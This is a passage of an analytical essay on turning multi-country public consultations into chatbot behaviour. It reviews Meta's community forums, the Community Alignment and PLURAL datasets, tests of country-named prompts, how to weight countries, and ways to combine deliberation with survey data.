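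Meta has acknowledged that people want to know more. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists several promises from April 2025. Meta would disclose more about how it uses results, the lab would hold calls with past participants to explain Meta's response, and outside researchers would get support to evaluate the data. Nearly a year later, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* still listed no product change that came from the deliberations in the five countries.

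Meta says on that page that the public in the five countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and connects the findings to its plans for "personal superintelligence". This is a generous reading of five separate deliberations. South Africans were the least supportive of agents that remember by default, and Indians were cautious about human-like interactions and relationships. Meta's summary includes the conditions that participants attached, such as transparency and user control, but omits the differences between countries.

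Companies can also welcome findings without changing anything. Cohere's chief AI officer said the 2025 forum on agents underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. A finding that contradicts a company's plans tests its commitment better. Indian participants turned against glasses that record on their own, which could be such a test if Meta reported whether it had rejected or changed a feature as a result.

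A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but observers have reason to want more than an assurance. *Democratising AI* points out that companies often have an incentive to hand difficult decisions to a representative deliberation when stakeholders make conflicting demands. A forum can then spare a company some criticism even if the public's answer suits the company.

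Critics also object to decisions Meta made about its other products. In January 2025, three months after the five-country forum, Meta announced that it would end its outside fact-checking programme, beginning in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *How Zuckerberg Reminded Everyone That Meta Doesn’t Care About the Global Majority* argued that a crowd-sourced replacement would struggle to match fact-checkers' local knowledge. It gave the example of the Indian term *gau rakshak*, or cow protector, whose associations with religious vigilantism an outsider could miss. The article is not about the forums. But ending fact-checking could affect people in India at least as much as an AI agent's default settings, and Meta chooses which of these decisions to consult them on.

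## Turning results from many countries into model behaviour

A developer that polls several countries gets a separate set of percentages from each, then has to decide how its chatbot should behave for everyone. The largest datasets made for this purpose record what people thought before any discussion. Training on such data can move a small model part of the way toward a country's values, while telling a model where the user lives has much less effect. When a developer combines results from several countries, how much weight it gives each country can reverse the outcome.

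### What principles, preference data and instructions leave out

Anyone can read and criticise written principles, but a short rule leaves out the reasons behind an opinion. People in Butaleja turned against sending flood warnings by text message because phone signals were unreliable. If the rule were only "do not recommend text warnings", it would still apply after a new phone mast made the signal reliable.

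Organisers can keep participants' reasons by writing them into the principles. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 participants compared a constitution built from people's stated reasons and values with one inferred from their choices alone. Forty-one personally preferred the first, and 43 thought it had better moral grounding, compared with two for the other. However, they rated only the constitutions, and one that reads well may not lead a model to give better answers.

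Preference data leave less to interpretation because they record choices between particular answers, but they usually don't record how strongly anyone felt. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer an answer with a joke about religion, valuing it at 0.6 and a plain answer at 0.5. The other 40 find the joke deeply offensive, and value that answer at 0 and the plain one at 1. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the joke wins 60 to 40, although its average value is 0.36 and the plain answer's is 0.70.

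Real choices are less consistent, which helps a little. Researchers often assume that someone who values two answers at a and b picks the first with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

A higher β means people more reliably pick the answer they value more. If β is 10, the 60 people with a slight preference pick the joke 73% of the time, so it wins 44% of all comparisons and loses overall. If β is 20, it wins 53% of them.

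Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee an average value above roughly 2/β of the best possible, or about a fifth when β is 10. This is a worst case, not a measurement of real models. The standard methods guarantee even less because they fit one set of scores to everybody, as if all the choices came from what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". A minority's choices then slightly lower the score of the majority's favourite answer, but the model may still give that answer every time.

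A developer can also leave the model as it is and add an instruction for each country. This is cheap, and the developer can update the instructions after each new poll. But if an instruction only names the country, the model receives nothing that participants said and has to rely on what it has already learned about the country.

### Community Alignment and the answers nobody offered

Preference data can also miss an opinion because none of the answers on offer expressed it. A grieving person may want religious comfort from a chatbot, but cannot choose it if every answer is secular. A study led by Meta researchers, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), investigated how often this happens.

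YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching them to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers selected the other three so that two leaned toward opposite values and one was balanced.

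Most of the requests tested two contrasts, tradition versus secular reasoning and security versus self-expression, which explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. People's preferences on both varied widely within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues think the similarity may be because the requests were mundane. Questions about abortion might have separated the countries more.

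The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The mismatch is probably smaller than this suggests, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

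The narrow range matters for training data because developers usually have a model generate each answer independently and then ask people to choose among them. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a security-minded one. When Zhang and colleagues instead told one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

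Varied sets of answers also made it possible to train models toward a particular value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets expressed the chosen value better than the original model in about half of comparisons, no better than chance. With varied sets, they did so in roughly 70% to 90%. However, another language model both picked the "preferred" answers and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would like the fine-tuned models.

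The researchers used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. Developers can therefore see some of the reasons and disagreements that most datasets don't record, but standard training may still average them away.

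### PLURAL and training data from surveys

Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL without asking anyone to compare chatbot answers. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They turned its answers into training data in four steps:

1. They kept 41 of 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing.
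2. They drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the population on sex, age and education.
3. For each person and group of questions, a language model read the person's answers and demographic details. It then invented five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with a reply the person would like and one they would not.
4. A language model expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers.

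The paper puts the total at about 500,000 examples, though these steps would produce 410,000. The same process could cover all 92 countries.

In a hand check of 50 examples from PLURAL, 98% were faithful to the person's survey answers. But respondents only ticked boxes, and the language model made up the arguments for their answers. Its instructions were to take sides and argue strongly, so someone who slightly agreed with a statement may appear in the data as a firm believer.

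The researchers trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They compared each version's answers with a different international study, based on about 17,300 middle managers. The gap between the model and the country shrank by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). The five versions still resembled one another far more than the countries do, and kept only about 18% of the differences between the countries. A different training method raised this to 30%.

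People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers from the trained and original models without knowing which was which. They picked the trained model's answer 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, PLURAL won 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, where the difference was again not significant.

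These percentages probably overstate the difference a user would notice, because the researchers used the 36 situations in which the two models' scores differed most. The raters were also mostly men, and most of the Indian and Brazilian raters were under 30.

Raters judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which answer they wanted. One Japanese rater wrote that society there values harmony, but that "I personally place more importance on individual expression". The researchers also asked about personal values but did not report the results. Their test shows that PLURAL can make a model sound more Indian to Indians, but not that Indians would choose to use it.

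### Telling a model where the user lives

If naming a country in the prompt had the same effect, training separate versions would be unnecessary. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using four models and 101 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 countries, including Egypt, Kenya and India. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the answers given by people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1.

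One prompt began with "I am from" and the country's name. Another asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance, compared with asking the question in English without naming a country.

| Model | Distance without the country | Reduction from "I am from…" | Reduction from asking for a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
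| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Naming the user's country closed about a tenth of the gap at best, and it slightly widened the gap for Qwen. Asking for a prediction closed more of the gap for every model except Claude, for which the two methods worked about equally well. The models therefore seem to contain more information about national opinion than their answers reflect when a user mentions a country. That may be the right behaviour, since a user who mentions being Egyptian has not asked for the typical Egyptian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is better.

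Predictions improved most on religion and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. A developer that relied on them could estimate roughly how religious a country is but still be wrong about what its people think of their government.

Other evidence also suggests that a country's name has little effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that it reduced their small model's gap by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and the reduction was not statistically significant. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched its six closest countries about equally well, as if it were giving an average of their opinions.

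Even a perfect prompt could not entirely close the gap between a model's answers and a country's, because a single answer cannot match a divided population. If 60% of a country answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away from the country's answers.

### Counting people or counting countries

A developer that wants one rule for all its users has to decide how much each country's result counts. Suppose it asks people in three countries whether a chatbot should offer religious comfort to grieving users unless they decline it. The numbers in this example are invented.

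| Country | Adults | Chatbot users | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 million | 20 million | 60% |
| Medium | 20 million | 15 million | 30% |
| Small | 10 million | 8 million | 35% |

The proposal passes with 56% support if every adult counts equally, but it fails with 42% if every country counts equally and with 45% if only current users count.

Counting every adult equally lets a very large country decide for everyone else. Counting every country equally protects small ones, but gives someone in the small country 20 times the influence of someone in the large one. Counting users may seem fair because they live with the result, but it gives more say to places where people could already afford the technology. One compromise weights each country by the square root of its population, which here gives 50.2%, practically a tie.

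Organisers can also choose weights without meaning to. If they survey 300 people in each country and pool the answers, they give every country equal weight. Correcting for population afterwards gives the large country's 300 people 87% of the weight and raises the margin of error from about 3 points to about 5.

No statistical test can determine which weights are fair, so a developer should announce the weights it will use before it sees the results. It should also publish each country's result separately so outsiders can check whether other weights would have changed the decision.

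The weights can go straight into training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use this formula:

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

L is the total error that training is meant to reduce, Lᵢ is the model's average error on person i's choices, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Averaging the errors on each person's choices first prevents someone who compared a hundred pairs of answers from outweighing someone who compared ten.

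Sana and colleagues tested this on the PRISM dataset, with weights meant to make its raters resemble American adults. They also tried a simpler approach. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, with quotas for seven traits, and trained only on the panel's choices. A language model judged the results against the principles from Collective Constitutional AI. The panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons with a model trained on all 1,394 raters, while the weighted version won only 52.0%.

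Who supplies the preferences therefore matters, even when the alternative is ten times as much data. But country was not one of the seven traits, and only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. So a panel can match a country's age, education and religion even if most of its members live elsewhere.

### One global rule, national rules or individual settings

The developer can give the model different rules in different countries. In the invented example, a global rule in favour of religious comfort would suit 56% of adults, while following each country's own majority would suit 61%. The gain is small because most of the disagreement is within countries. The 80 million people outvoted in the large country outnumber everyone in the other two combined.

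Individual settings could satisfy nearly everyone in this case. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, concludes that providers might benefit from personalising answers because preferences diverge. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country, which also favours individual settings over national versions.

But someone still has to choose the default settings, and a stored preference about religion or politics could endanger a user who shares a phone with family. Settings also cannot resolve questions that affect other people, such as whether AI glasses may film strangers.

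National rules make most sense where countries differ, such as in their laws, school curricula or medical services. They are riskier on questions of rights. Agarwal and colleagues found that training on PLURAL hardly changed how their models answered questions about gender equality, perhaps because the models had already had safety training. Matching public opinion in some countries more closely could require a model to argue that men have a greater right to jobs than women. A woman there who asked for career advice would then get the average national opinion instead of help with her own plans.

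A global rule can protect people whose neighbours would vote against them. Its weakness is that companies in rich countries have written most such rules so far.

OpenAI combines universal limits with local adaptation. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets some limits that apply everywhere, including bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. In OpenAI's consumer products, a local version may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

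Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported a harder case the same day. OpenAI and G42, a company chaired by the brother of the United Arab Emirates' president, were working on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. A person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. It is unclear whether OpenAI's promises about consumer products would cover a version made for a government.

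The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where the law restricts content. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content. Someone there who asks about gay rights might get an honest notice that the request breaks the law, but no answer to the question.

A government could defend restrictions like these by citing a poll in which most people favoured "respecting national values". A developer could reduce this risk by deciding, before it consults anyone, which rights no national result can override, and by asking participants about specific restrictions instead of national values in general.

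### Adding deliberation to survey data

Surveys reach far more people than deliberation does. The survey behind PLURAL has about 175 times as many respondents as Meta's five-country forum had participants, and its interviewers visited people in person. Turning the answers into training data then takes little more than computer time.

But respondents gave their first impressions, mostly of subjects other than AI. Community Alignment found that the contrasts between countries in the World Values Survey did not appear in everyday requests to a chatbot, so a person's opinion on obedience in children may be a poor predictor of how that person wants a chatbot to plan a holiday.

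One way to combine the methods is to use a small deliberation to correct a large survey. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of 3,000 people surveyed support a proposal. In a deliberative poll of 200 people from the same population, support falls from 62% to 48%, while support in a control group does not change. Subtracting the 14-point fall from the survey result gives an estimate that 46% of the population would support the proposal after deliberating.

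The correction is much less precise than the survey. If 22% of participants switched from yes to no and 8% switched the other way, the margin of error on the change is about 7 points, so the corrected figure could still be a majority. The method also assumes that people who did not take part would have changed their minds in the same way. Applying one country's correction to another would be even riskier, because approval of AI rose far more in Nigeria than in South Africa during Meta's forum.

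The correction is unnecessary where deliberation barely changes people's opinions, as with Indian opinion on glasses that record only on command. A developer could run deliberations on a range of questions in a few countries, then use surveys in other countries for the kinds of question on which opinions barely changed.

Deliberation can also provide a test for models trained on cheaper data. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls to compare the effect of deliberation on participants' opinions with the effect of a language model on its users' opinions. If a model moves people in a very different direction from balanced discussion, its answers deserve a closer look. The comparison depends on the quality of the original briefings, and American polls are a poor standard for users in Malawi.

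The most direct way to combine deliberation with preference data would be to have people deliberate before they supply the data. Sana and colleagues drew a panel of only 145 people, whose 5,737 comparisons, about 40 each, measurably changed a small model. A deliberative poll of 200 people could produce that much data if participants compared a model's answers at the end of the weekend, with someone reading the answers aloud where necessary. Participants could also record their reasons and how strongly they felt.

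To test whether the discussion improved the model, organisers could randomly assign half the recruits to compare answers without deliberating, then train a second model on their choices. A new sample from the same district could then deliberate and compare the two models without knowing which was which.
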